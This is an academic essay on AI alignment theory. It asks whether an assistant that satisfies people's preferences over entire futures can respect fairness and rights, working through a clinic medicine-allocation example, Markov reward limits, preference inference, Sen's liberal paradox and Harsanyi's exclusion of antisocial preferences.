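Russell could reply that the machine is meant to be neutral about this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that we may not be able to articulate our values and needs, so we must design technologies that respond to them "whatever they are". Gardels quotes him as saying that no one he knows of in the field thinks there is a single universal set of human values to put into the machine.

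There are good reasons for this restraint. A designer with a mistaken view of fairness could affect every clinic that buys the software, whereas a nurse with the same view affects only one. People also change their minds about morality, and a machine built around one decade's opinions might make that harder.

However, neutrality about what people want is easier to defend than neutrality about what to do for them. An assistant trying to learn the visitor's preferences should listen to him as carefully as it listens to the nurse, but it does not follow that it should give his wish any weight when it hands out the dose. The difficulty of articulating our values is a reason for the assistant to keep learning, but the visitor has already stated his wish clearly. Disagreement about how to live also gives his wish little support. It is a reason to let him live by his own ideas, but he is asking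 that Ben not get the medicine.

Acting neutrally on everyone's preferences is also a moral position, since it makes what people want decisive. Tasioulas rejects that position, as does a believer who thinks that God forbids favouritism. The assistant can count her conviction as a preference, but her preference that people avoid favouritism is not her reason for thinking it wrong. Russell himself departs from strict neutrality when he agrees with Harsanyi that sadistic preferences should be ignored.

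A more modest defence treats neutrality as a rule for machines, with no implications about what is right. A court interpreter translates a bigot's testimony faithfully without having to agree with it, and courts would work worse if interpreters improved what witnesses said. This is a reasonable model for an assistant that drafts letters or passes on messages. It fits the clinic less well, because the assistant there decides who gets the medicine. A defender who relies on this defence has also given up the entire-futures reply's conclusion that a machine which satisfies preferences does not neglect fairness. She now claims that if the machine does neglect fairness, the people it serves are at fault.

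### Limiting what may matter

Those who find this unsatisfactory might restrict which features of a future a preference may be about. Bales thinks that expected utility theory is informative for predicting AI systems only if the utility function is restricted, and that justifying the restrictions takes substantive knowledge of what the systems will be like. He suggests, among other things, that successful agents may tend to have fairly simple utility functions.

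Simplicity would count against an assistant that hands out doses according to a long string of random letters, but not against one that always favours Ana. "Ana gets the dose" is much simpler than a description of a fair toss, which has to include the odds, the rule and the alternatives.

A designer could instead allow only the features that the people concerned care about. This would exclude the random letters and the metal of the coin, unless someone cared about them. But the instruction to satisfy people's actual preferences already sets this limit, and the visitor does care about Ben's family.

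Broome's limit counts a difference between outcomes only if it is rational to care about it. This would at least exclude the visitor's reason. Piper objects that rankings can break conditions of this kind and still be perfectly consistent, so the conditions do little to protect consistency, and they make the theory less applicable to actual people. In the clinic, for example, if the assistant's model of preferences left out where Ben's family comes from, the assistant could not represent what the visitor wants, and it might not see why he keeps offering to toss the coin himself. The assistant would do better to represent his wish accurately and give it no weight. But this would require deciding which preferences ought to count, and a list of permitted features does not settle that.

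Such a list would not exclude a preference for unfairness anyway. To accommodate the nurse, it has to include whether the assistant tossed a fair coin. Suppose the visitor may no longer appeal to Ben's family, but dislikes equal treatment in itself. He can rank every future without a fair toss above every future with one, using the same feature as the nurse but reversing her order. To allow her ranking and exclude his, the designer would need a rule that when two people have equal claims, a fair toss is better than favouring one of them. That rule would give the machine a reason to be fair that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

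## Can a machine learn preferences over entire futures from what people do?

An assistant can follow an instruction to satisfy people's actual preferences only if it can find out what they are. To do that, it needs a format that can represent a preference like the nurse's, and evidence that distinguishes her preferences from others she might have had.

The usual format in machine learning scores each step rather than each entire future. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is normally a Markov reward, a score for each step that depends only on the current state and action. The system adds up these scores, often giving later ones less weight.

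### One dose each

Suppose the clinic receives one dose on Monday and another on Tuesday, and Ana and Ben need both equally. The nurse would rather see Ana get the first and Ben the second (AB) than see either patient get both (AA or BB). Let *R*(A) be the reward for giving a dose to Ana and *R*(B) the reward for giving one to Ben. If the clinic is in the same state each morning, preferring AB to AA requires

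*R*(A) + *R*(B) > *R*(A) + *R*(A), so *R*(B) > *R*(A).

Preferring AB to BB requires

*R*(A) + *R*(B) > *R*(B) + *R*(B), so *R*(A) > *R*(B).

These cannot both be true, so no Markov reward with a single state expresses her preference.

Adding the day of the week to the state would solve this case, since the assistant could get a reward for choosing Ana on Mondays and Ben on Tuesdays. But the nurse is presumably just as happy with Ben first and Ana second. Whatever the reward for each patient on each day, AB and BA together earn the same total as AA and BB together, because both pairs contain the same four rewards. So AB and BA cannot both beat AA and BB. The state needs to record who got the last dose. The assistant can then earn 1 for giving the next dose to the other patient and 0 otherwise, which makes AB and BA worth 1 and AA and BB worth 0.

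Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this kind of failure is quite general. They let a designer define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type of definition, no Markov reward can express some of the tasks. One example is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

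They also generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can infer little from random tasks about how often moral concerns would fail in this way, but the results show that the failures are not confined to contrived examples. A further theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, which matters to a firm that sells one assistant to many clinics.

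*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward can fit preferences over histories only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a fifth axiom. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same event to the start of two histories may weaken or erase a person's preference between them, by a factor that depends only on the event, but may never reverse it. The nurse's preferences violate this axiom, because she wants Ben to get Tuesday's dose if Ana got Monday's, and Ana to get it if Ben got Monday's. The axiom is related to stationarity, which Russell says rational agents don't have to satisfy.

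The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. They give the person a utility function *u*, and the reward for an event *t* after a history *h* can then be the difference that the event makes:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*).

When the assistant adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the utilities of the complete history and the empty one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction, on the condition that the system's internal encoding always differs for different beginnings. An encoding that recorded that Ana got the dose but left out the toss would violate this condition. Bowling and colleagues add that a machine needs a complete memory of the past to compute such a reward, and may be unable to do so with limited resources.

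Some goals can't be expressed even with memory. Suppose the director wants the assistant to treat as many patients as possible while keeping the expected number of leaked files below one a year. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate independence and continuity, in which case no utility function over histories expresses them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also examines risk aversion and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. The nurse's interest in who would have got the dose if the coin had landed the other way makes the task modal, unless the history records the assistant's rule.

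### Remembering who got what

Two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries show why judging fairness requires memory of past deliveries. Under the first plan, one country gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then the other does. Under the second, each gets 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, one country waits two months before receiving any. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Remembering to Be Fair* to argue that a machine may have to assess fairness along the way, such as every month or after every million doses, as well as at the end.

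They also work out when adding memory to the state is enough. Suppose a measure records how well each person has fared so far. A finite memory can track it if and only if the measure takes a limited number of values and a finite-state machine could work out the current value from the sequence of events. A tally of doses over one year meets both conditions, but an unlimited running tally does not.

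In their main simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server chooses which of five customers gets it. If that customer is not at the counter, the doughnut goes to waste. The reward at each step is the sum, over all customers, of the logarithm of one plus the number of doughnuts received so far. With two patients and two doses, this formula gives 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for one dose each and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for two doses to the same patient, so it favours sharing. The researchers' algorithm, FairQCM, learns from each real decision and from imagined versions of it with a different tally of past doughnuts. It scored higher than learners that had a tally but no imagined cases, and than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. FairQCM also did best in a simulation of a bank that had to lend equally often to two groups and still make a 10 per cent profit.

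These simulations are good evidence that a machine can learn to act on a standard of fairness that depends on history, but the researchers wrote the formula for that standard themselves, so the results are not evidence that a machine can learn it from people.

Later work has focused on how much of the past to keep. According to *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), a designer has to set the maximum length of the history in advance. Fairness over one length of history does not guarantee fairness over a shorter or longer one. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less weight, which keeps the memory limited however long the system runs. If a record keeps 90 per cent of its weight from each day to the next, a dose that Ana got ten days ago counts about a third as much as a dose today.

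This seems reasonable for doses, since few people think Ana should go without because of a dose she had ten years ago. But it would be a bad way to remember promises. A promise the nurse made to Ana a year ago binds the nurse as much as it did on the first day, unless Ana has released her.

### Nineteen million questions

A designer who wanted to avoid all these choices could try to learn the nurse's ranking of entire futures directly. Suppose the assistant has four options each day, to give the dose to Ana, give it to Ben, toss a coin, or keep the dose until tomorrow. Over ten days, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of acts, even if we ignore how the coins land and whether anyone recovers. A strict ranking puts these sequences in one of 1,048,576! possible orders. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so a method that works for every ranking needs at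 least

log₂(1,048,576!) ≈ 19.5 million

comparisons in the worst case. A nurse who answered one question a second without sleeping would need about 225 days. The result would still be only an order, without the numbers that lotteries require, and an eleventh day would quadruple the number of sequences.

Nobody proposes to learn preferences over entire futures in this way. The usual method is to choose a few features of a future and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), for example, each answer to a question about preferences rules out some combinations of weights, and the method returns all the combinations that fit the answers. The number of questions can be manageable because the designer has already decided what the person may care about. If the features are the number of doses Ana gets and the number Ben gets, no weights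 will make one dose each score higher than both two doses for Ana and two doses for Ben. Adding a third feature, the number of patients who got at least one dose, solves the problem, but someone has to think of including it, and of including the toss.

A utility function over whole histories can express much more than a Markov reward, but it is also underconstrained, so a person's behavior gives a machine much less guidance in inferring it. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this trade-off in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

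### Why does the night nurse alternate?

Another nurse works nights, and for a year she has alternated doses between Ana and Ben. She may value fairness. She may just be following a habit, or she may fear a complaint from a patient who goes without twice in a row. Suppose all three hypotheses predict her choices equally well. By Bayes' rule, the evidence *E* changes the odds between two hypotheses *h*₁ and *h*₂ as follows:

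*P*(*h*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*h*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *h*₁) / *P*(*E* | *h*₂)] × [*P*(*h*₁) / *P*(*h*₂)].

Since the hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. If the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.5 for fairness, 0.3 for habit and 0.2 for fear, it will have the same probabilities after 365 nights.

The difference matters once the assistant takes over. If the night nurse fears complaints, the assistant can satisfy her by giving every dose to whichever patient complains more loudly. Suppose nobody will be able to complain, and alternating doses makes extra work for her, which reduces its value to her by 2. Before subtracting that, alternating is worth 10 to her if she values fairness and nothing otherwise. An assistant that started with a probability of 0.5 that she values fairness expects alternating to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so it continues. One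 that started with a probability of 0.1 expects 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so it stops. Both have watched the same nurse for a year, but they disagree about whether to give Ben his turn because they started with different probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a person's behaviour by a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into acts and includes her biases and mistakes. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So even if an observer knows what the night nurse would do in every situation, her behaviour is compatible with her wanting anything at all.

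Scientists often deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The nurse wants nothing, and her planner produces the same acts whatever the reward.
- She is perfectly rational and wants only to perform the acts she performs, much as in the construction that rationalises any policy.
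- She wants to avoid exactly those acts, and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.

Explanations that most people would find reasonable are probably longer, because they have to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language. They also show that every explanation has a counterpart of similar length with the reward reversed. If "she values fairness and usually acts on it" fits the evidence, so does "she hates fairness and usually fails to prevent it".

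The night nurse's beliefs add to the uncertainty, since she may alternate because she thinks two doses in a row are dangerous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves uncertain about its beliefs, as well as its aims. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate preferences from choices, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the underlying preferences remain uncertain. For instance, all three hypotheses predict that the nurse will still alternate if the delivery comes an hour later.

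To tell the hypotheses apart, the assistant needs a situation where they predict different things. Suppose a mix-up gives Ana two doses in a row. Suppose also that a nurse who values fairness would give Ben the next two with probability 0.8, while a nurse who follows a habit would do so with probability 0.1. If Ben gets the next two, the odds that the nurse values fairness rather than follows a habit rise eightfold.

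However, the figures of 0.8 and 0.1 come from a view about how fair-minded people behave, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observation alone can't supply that view. They call such views normative assumptions. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's motives and so must share some of these assumptions.

### Asking, and other remedies

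The obvious remedy is to ask the night nurse why she alternates. *Vision* (2026), a position paper on assistants that act on their own initiative, suggests that an assistant should recognise when watching someone has left it uncertain, and that it might then ask that person. Her answer is also behaviour, so the assistant has to interpret it. If she would say "to be fair" with a probability of 0.9 when she values fairness and 0.6 when she fears complaints, that answer raises the odds that she values fairness rather than fears complaints by only half. The assistant may learn more by asking whether she would want it to alternate even if no patient could ever find out. Even a vague answer can mention something missing from the list of features that a year of watching might not reveal.

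A second approach is to observe people when the machine already knows what they are trying to achieve. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how rewards relate to behaviour from such tasks. The night nurse could play a game for points, and the assistant could learn how she typically falls short. This would help rule out the possibility that she always does the opposite of what she wants. But it still assumes that she behaves the same way with patients as in the game, and a person who shares doses fairly might play a game ruthlessly.

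Temporal logic and reward machines solve a different problem. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about order and time, such as "nobody gets a second dose until everyone has had one". A reward machine moves between a finite number of internal states as events happen, and these states determine the reward. *DeepDFA* (2026) gives the example of a game where a player must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door, and never touch lava.

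Such a machine is well suited to promises. It enters the state "promise to Ana open" when the nurse makes the promise and leaves that state only when she keeps the promise or Ana releases her from it, so the promise loses no weight with time. However, tracking ten separate promises, each open or closed, requires up to 1,024 states, one for each combination.

Someone also has to specify the machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls specification by human experts a bottleneck and tries to learn the machine from sequences of states. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton instead of a person to judge which of two sequences is better. This is convenient when the designer already knows the task, but it cannot reveal what the nurse prefers. A machine inferred from a year of alternating doses also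 would not show whether she acts from fairness, habit or fear.

Language models might supply the missing assumptions. They learn from vast amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so a language model would presumably rate it much more likely that the night nurse values fairness than that she hates it and keeps failing. This is a sensible starting point, but it would still be a prior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and others in which people's judgements about rationality or their own values changed with discussion or the order of the questions. A model trained mostly on one culture's explanations could misinterpret the behaviour of a nurse from another. It could also interpret Ben's silence as contentment if most writers have described patients like him that way.

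### What recent assistants learn

The most ambitious assistance game so far is set in a version of the building game Minecraft. In Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell co-authored, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer. The assistant plans by predicting which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next.

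The assistant works fairly well. With simulated people, it built about a quarter of the house and saved them about 65 actions. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones.

In this game, a preference is a finished arrangement of blocks. The players earn 1 point for each placement or removal that brings the house closer to the plan and lose 1 for each that takes it further away. Apart from any discount for delay, the total depends only on how much closer the house is at the end. Someone may want to lay the last block herself, or to have the assistant ask before it knocks down her wall, but neither wish is among the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. This limit is specific to the experiment, since Laidlaw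 and colleagues allow the hidden goal of an assistance game to be any information that defines the task.

They also outline a version for language models, in which the state would contain all previous messages and the goals would be tasks described in ordinary language. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. This would come closer to preferences over entire futures, because the second model could also evaluate how the assistant had gone about the task. But it would have to assess more than whether the task was completed, and it would have access only to the messages.

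Two theoretical papers from 2026 use simpler preferences than those over entire futures. The running example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is a person who wants to build one of two shapes from blocks, and the reward depends on the current state, the current actions and which shape she wants. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a human and an assistant play many rounds, and each round's reward depends only on their actions in that round and the human's current preference.

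That preference may change between rounds, but the whole sequence of preferences has to be fixed before the game begins. A nurse may want Ana to get Monday's dose and Ben to get Tuesday's, but if the assistant gives Monday's dose to Ben, she will want Ana to get Tuesday's. Her preference on Tuesday therefore depends on what the assistant did on Monday. The paper excludes preferences that adapt to the course of play, and proves fundamental limits on learning how best to assist someone who has them. A designer could add past allocations to the description of each round, but the paper's model does not include them.

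An assistant can be uncertain only among goals it can represent. Suppose the clinic's assistant considers only two possibilities, that the nurse prefers to give the dose to Ana or that she prefers to give it to Ben. It picks Ana, and the nurse stops it because there was no coin toss. The assistant takes this as evidence that she prefers Ben and offers him the next dose, but she stops it again. After a few weeks, it may conclude that she keeps changing her mind, although she has made the same objection every time.

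## What happens to a right when everyone's preferences are added up?

The clinic's assistant might eventually learn everyone's preferences correctly, including the nurse's views on coin tosses. It would still have to combine them, because the nurse and the visitor want different things. The simplest method is to add up the numbers people give each future and choose the future with the highest total. Russell describes this as maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. We can assume for now that the numbers share a common scale. If a right is one more thing people prefer, it enters this sum along with everything else.

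### Ten thousand spectators

Tasioulas's Romans enjoy watching lions kill Christians. Suppose one victim loses 1,000 by dying in the arena and each spectator gains 0.1. With *n* spectators, the killing changes the total by

0.1 × *n* − 1,000,

which is positive once there are more than 10,000 of them.

A defender of the entire-futures reply will say that this leaves out everyone else who cares about the victim's right to life. Suppose 100,000 people elsewhere object to the killing, and each loses 0.05 if it happens. The losses now total 1,000 + 100,000 × 0.05 = 6,000, so it takes more than 60,000 spectators to outweigh them. If there are 50,000 spectators, the objectors' preferences save the victim. But if half of the objectors stop caring, the threshold falls to 35,000 and he dies, although he has done nothing to weaken his claim to live.

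His right may be strict in one person's ranking, but in the sum it becomes a weight whose size depends on how many people care and how much. Many of the objectors may believe that no number of spectators could justify the killing, yet each of them still contributes only 0.05. If the assistant gave such a belief infinite weight instead, a single objector could settle the matter, but so could a single spectator who felt as absolutely about the games.

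The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought that critics relied on unrealistic cases, since no real persecutors want anything intensely enough to outweigh what their victims suffer. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that the desire need not be intense, because for any strength of desire, some ratio of persecutors to victims will be large enough to outweigh the suffering. If each spectator gained only 0.001, the threshold would be a million spectators, which is not an unusual audience for a broadcast.

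Hare also argued that our moral intuitions are made for ordinary life and may mislead us in strange cases. Chang points out that this doesn't show they mislead us in this one. Prejudice can also decide a close question, such as whether to restrict immigration. At the clinic, any ill will towards Ben is enough to decide between the two patients if nothing else separates them.

### Eight friends

This can happen without ill will. Suppose Ana and Ben each value the dose at 10, and each of Ana's eight friends values her getting it at 1. The total is 18 if Ana gets it and 10 if Ben does. The assistant gives it to Ana because she has more friends, even though her claim is no stronger than Ben's.

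The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about other people getting them. In Chang's account, Dworkin says that including external preferences in the sum is a form of double counting. If they were counted, a patient's prospects would depend on how much other people like or respect him, as well as on what those people need for themselves.

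The charge of double counting is weak if taken literally, because the assistant counts each friend once. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving the friends out would undercount them, and Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it. The argument depends on what the assistant is supposed to treat equally, which addition alone can't settle. The friends belong in the sum if the assistant must treat each preference equally, but not if it must treat each patient's claim to the dose equally, because including them counts Ana's recovery through nine people and Ben's through one.

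Dworkin's remedy is to count only personal preferences, which restores the tie at 10 each. It also protects the man in the arena, since the spectators' pleasure in his death no longer counts. But the nurse's wish for a coin toss is also an external preference, because she is not a patient and the wish is about how other people get a chance of treatment. The concern of the 100,000 objectors is external too. The remedy therefore removes most of the preferences that were supposed to bring fairness and rights into the sum. It leaves only what Ana and Ben want for themselves, which may include a fair chance.

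Dworkin would go further and ignore a person's wish to have less of something so that others can have more. Chang thinks this goes too far, because a planner would then have to treat recycling out of conviction as a distortion to correct. Ana might want to leave the dose to Ben because he has small children, and an assistant that ignored that wish would have some reason to talk her out of it. Chang would count moral convictions that guide a person's own life, but not those about how other people live.

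The distinction also explains why Dworkin thought democracies need rights. A white applicant who favours a segregated law school may want a better chance of a place, or may despise black people, or both, and we can't tell which from his vote. Rights protect minorities from decisions that probably won a majority because of contempt. An assistant that knew people's motives perfectly could remove the contempt before adding up their preferences, but one that still couldn't tell fairness from habit after watching the night nurse for a year would find that harder.

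### Prude and Lewd

A person can also have external preferences about how someone else uses a right. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, holds that society should leave you free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours object. He shows that this kind of freedom can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

Two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but wants even more to make Prude read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption". The utilities in the table are invented to fit these rankings.

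| Who reads the book | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prude | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Lewd | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose each man has the right to decide what he reads. The paradox then takes three steps.

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is up to Lewd, and he prefers to read it. So "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is up to Prude, and he prefers not to. So "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads".
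3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, an option is better than another if everyone prefers it. So "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads".

These judgements form a circle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another is judged better. Sen proved that no method of social choice can accept every possible set of preferences, always follow a preference that everyone shares, and let at least two people each decide one such private matter.

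The paradox arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and nobody would object. But entire futures include what other people read, so anyone who accepts the entire-futures reply has to deal with the paradox. Redescribing the outcomes, which worked for the nurse's coin toss, may not help here. The blog Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even when each person conceives of the same events differently. The conflict is also not limited to Sen's idea of freedom, since *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* derives a version of it from the account of freedom that Philip Pettit defends.

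Adding up utilities avoids the circle, because totals are numbers and can be ranked in order. The highest total is 15, so an assistant that maximises the sum gets Prude to read the book.

Allan Gibbard thinks this outcome need not be illiberal, because people can waive their rights. If Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to, each gets an outcome he prefers to the one in which Lewd reads it. Sen replies that Lewd may not want the deal if he values minding his own business. Chang argues that if Lewd rejects the deal on principle, he does not prefer it, all things considered, so his right does not conflict with a unanimous preference. This fits the entire-futures reply, which counts Lewd's liberal principles among his preferences. One such liberal, even a bystander, is enough to break the unanimity, but may not change which outcome has the higher total. If a bystander's preference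 for Lewd reading the book instead of Prude counts for 1, the totals are 6 for Lewd reading it and 15 for Prude reading it, so Prude still gets the book.

A waiver also has to come from the person whose right it is. Prude agrees to read the book only because Lewd would otherwise read it. Suppose the book is in a language Lewd cannot read. Prude then has nothing to gain from a deal, so he keeps his right and leaves the book closed. But the totals are still 10 if nobody reads it and 15 if Prude does, so the assistant would make him read it for Lewd's amusement, even though he has not waived his right.

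### If everyone prefers the unfair future

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2001) make the most serious argument for treating fairness as one more taste. They defend welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter in assessing a policy. They allow the distribution of utility to count as well as its sum, so their argument does not depend on adding utilities up. The functions they consider assign numbers to complete descriptions of the world, which are much like Russell's complete futures.

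Let *W* be a designer's score for futures. Suppose each person has the same utility in future *f* as in future *g*, but *W* ranks *f* higher because *f* is fairer. Now suppose everyone in *g* gets a little more of something they all want. If *W* is continuous and the improvement is small enough, *f* still scores higher. But everyone now prefers the improved *g*, so *W* violates the Pareto principle.

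Compare two futures in which Ana gets the dose, one after a fair toss and the other because the assistant picked her. Suppose none of the twenty people at the clinic, including Ben, cares about the difference. The designer adds up their utilities and gives the future with the toss a bonus of 5 for fairness. Now suppose everyone also gets a cup of tea worth 0.1 in the future without the toss. This raises its total by only 2, so the designer still ranks the future with the toss higher, although all twenty people would prefer the one with the tea.

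Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness like any other taste. If each of the twenty valued the toss at 0.2, it would be worth 4 in total and outweigh the tea. The entire-futures reply treats fairness the same way, and this treatment never requires the assistant to choose a future that everyone opposes. Any continuous score that also values fairness for its own sake will sometimes require the assistant to choose such a future.

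One problem with welfarism is that it ignores where utility comes from. Sen imagines two futures in which a rich person loses utility and a poor person gains it. In one, the government redistributes some of the rich person's wealth. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich person for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both futures, a welfarist has to rank the futures equally.

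Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies that the proof depends on continuity and a condition called independence, and that logic requires neither. Chang treats fairness as a right that people can waive, so the fairest option stands unless everyone prefers another. At the clinic, the assistant would take account of the toss until everyone preferred the tea, and then choose the tea. This rule respects every unanimous preference and still uses information about fairness.

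It isn't continuous, though. Suppose everyone else still gets a full cup of tea. The tea wins if Ben's cup is worth a millionth of a point to him, but the toss wins if he loses a millionth of a point. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that such a small change should alter the whole basis of the decision. Chang thinks the two cases differ in kind, because the assistant asks Ben to give something up for others only in the second. This answer is good when Ben would stand up for himself, but less good when he has been put last for so long that he would waive anything.

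Chang's rule also violates independence, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on whether a third is available. The rule ranks Prude reading the book above nobody reading it if Lewd reading it is also an option, because Prude would then waive his right. Otherwise, it ranks nobody reading the book higher. This violation seems reasonable because it makes the outcome depend on whether Prude would agree, though Kaplow and Shavell call such violations absurd.

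Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, raise a different objection. They accept the result for a single society whose members' utilities are fixed. But social choice theorists usually take welfarism to require also that all societies use the same method of combining utilities, and the proof establishes that only with further assumptions. For example, the assistant at one clinic might count Ben's utility double because the clinic cheated him in the past, while the assistant at another counts everyone's equally. Neither assistant ever overrules a unanimous preference, but they treat Ben's utility differently because of a past wrong. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) reply that this is true but irrelevant, because ordinary principles of fairness also distinguish between options within one society. They seem to be right about the coin toss, since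 doubling Ben's weight gives the assistant no reason to toss a coin when Ben is equally well off either way.

The proof is little help in the arena case, even where its assumptions hold. The victim objects to dying there, so not everyone shares the spectators' preference and the Pareto principle does not apply. A welfarist could side with the victim by giving extra weight to the worst off. Ben's case is similar before anyone has chosen, because a coin toss gives him a half chance of the dose and picking Ana gives him none. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that one legal rule will rarely make everyone better off than another would.

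The argument is also weaker once preferences cover entire futures. Kaplow and Shavell use "utility" and "well-being" as synonyms, so they can say that a believer in fairness must sometimes make everyone worse off. But the father who died for his sons' education preferred a future that was worse for him. A whole community might likewise prefer, out of religious conviction, a future in which all its members are worse off. Overruling that preference would still need a good reason, but it would not make everyone worse off.

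### Leaving out malice

John Harsanyi, whose utilitarianism Diamond criticised, proposed the standard remedy for cases like the arena. He would exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum. If the spectators' pleasure is sadistic, it is not counted, so no crowd, however large, can outweigh the victim's 1,000.

The assistant has to exclude sadistic pleasure completely. If it only discounted that pleasure to a tenth of its strength, the killing would still go ahead with more than 100,000 spectators. Russell's upper limit on the weight of a murderous belief would have the same weakness if it applied to each believer separately.

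Some of what the spectators enjoy may be innocent. Suppose 0.02 of each person's 0.1 comes from the spectacle and the company. If only a real killing could provide these, 50,000 spectators would again be enough to balance the victim's loss. For such cases, Chang suggests asking whether actors pretending to suffer would do just as well. If they would, the assistant can hire actors, and the innocent pleasure gives it no reason to have anyone killed. The test doesn't help when people need a real killing for innocent reasons. The five patients who could live on one healthy person's organs bear him no malice, so Harsanyi's exclusion leaves their preferences in the sum.

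Ana's friends feel no malice toward Ben either. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for their family and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded. The choice between the two exclusions affects three preferences at the clinic differently.

| What the assistant counts | Ana's eight friends want her to have the dose | The visitor wants Ben to go without | The nurse wants a fair toss |
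|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All except antisocial ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only personal ones | No | No | No |

None of these rules keeps the nurse's preference and drops the other two. To write a rule that did, a designer would have to decide that a concern for equal treatment should affect who gets medicine but partiality to a friend should not, and that is already a view about fairness.

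Identifying antisocial preferences takes judgement too. Harsanyi's list of them includes resentment, yet people often resent something because it is unjust. Excluding resentment would remove the term that Russell was willing to add for Bob's. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments, such as money-burning games, in which people give up something of their own to make others worse off. The article distinguishes this from punishing someone for breaking a social norm. But a person who pays to punish a cheat also makes somebody worse off, so the assistant would need to know what counts as cheating before it could tell a sense of justice from spite.

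### Whose reason is it?

Perhaps the assistant adopts Harsanyi's exclusion because most people want machines to ignore sadistic wishes. But that preference would then have its own weight in the sum. In a society that loves the games, it may be as weak as the objections of the 100,000 people who each lost 0.05, and the exclusion would lapse where the victim most needs it. If the assistant counted only personal preferences, it could not count this one at all, because it concerns how much weight other people's wishes get.

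Harsanyi held that utilitarianism is founded on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can never oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it. This is a claim about what we owe one another, not about what most people want, so it would hold in Rome even if every Roman disagreed.

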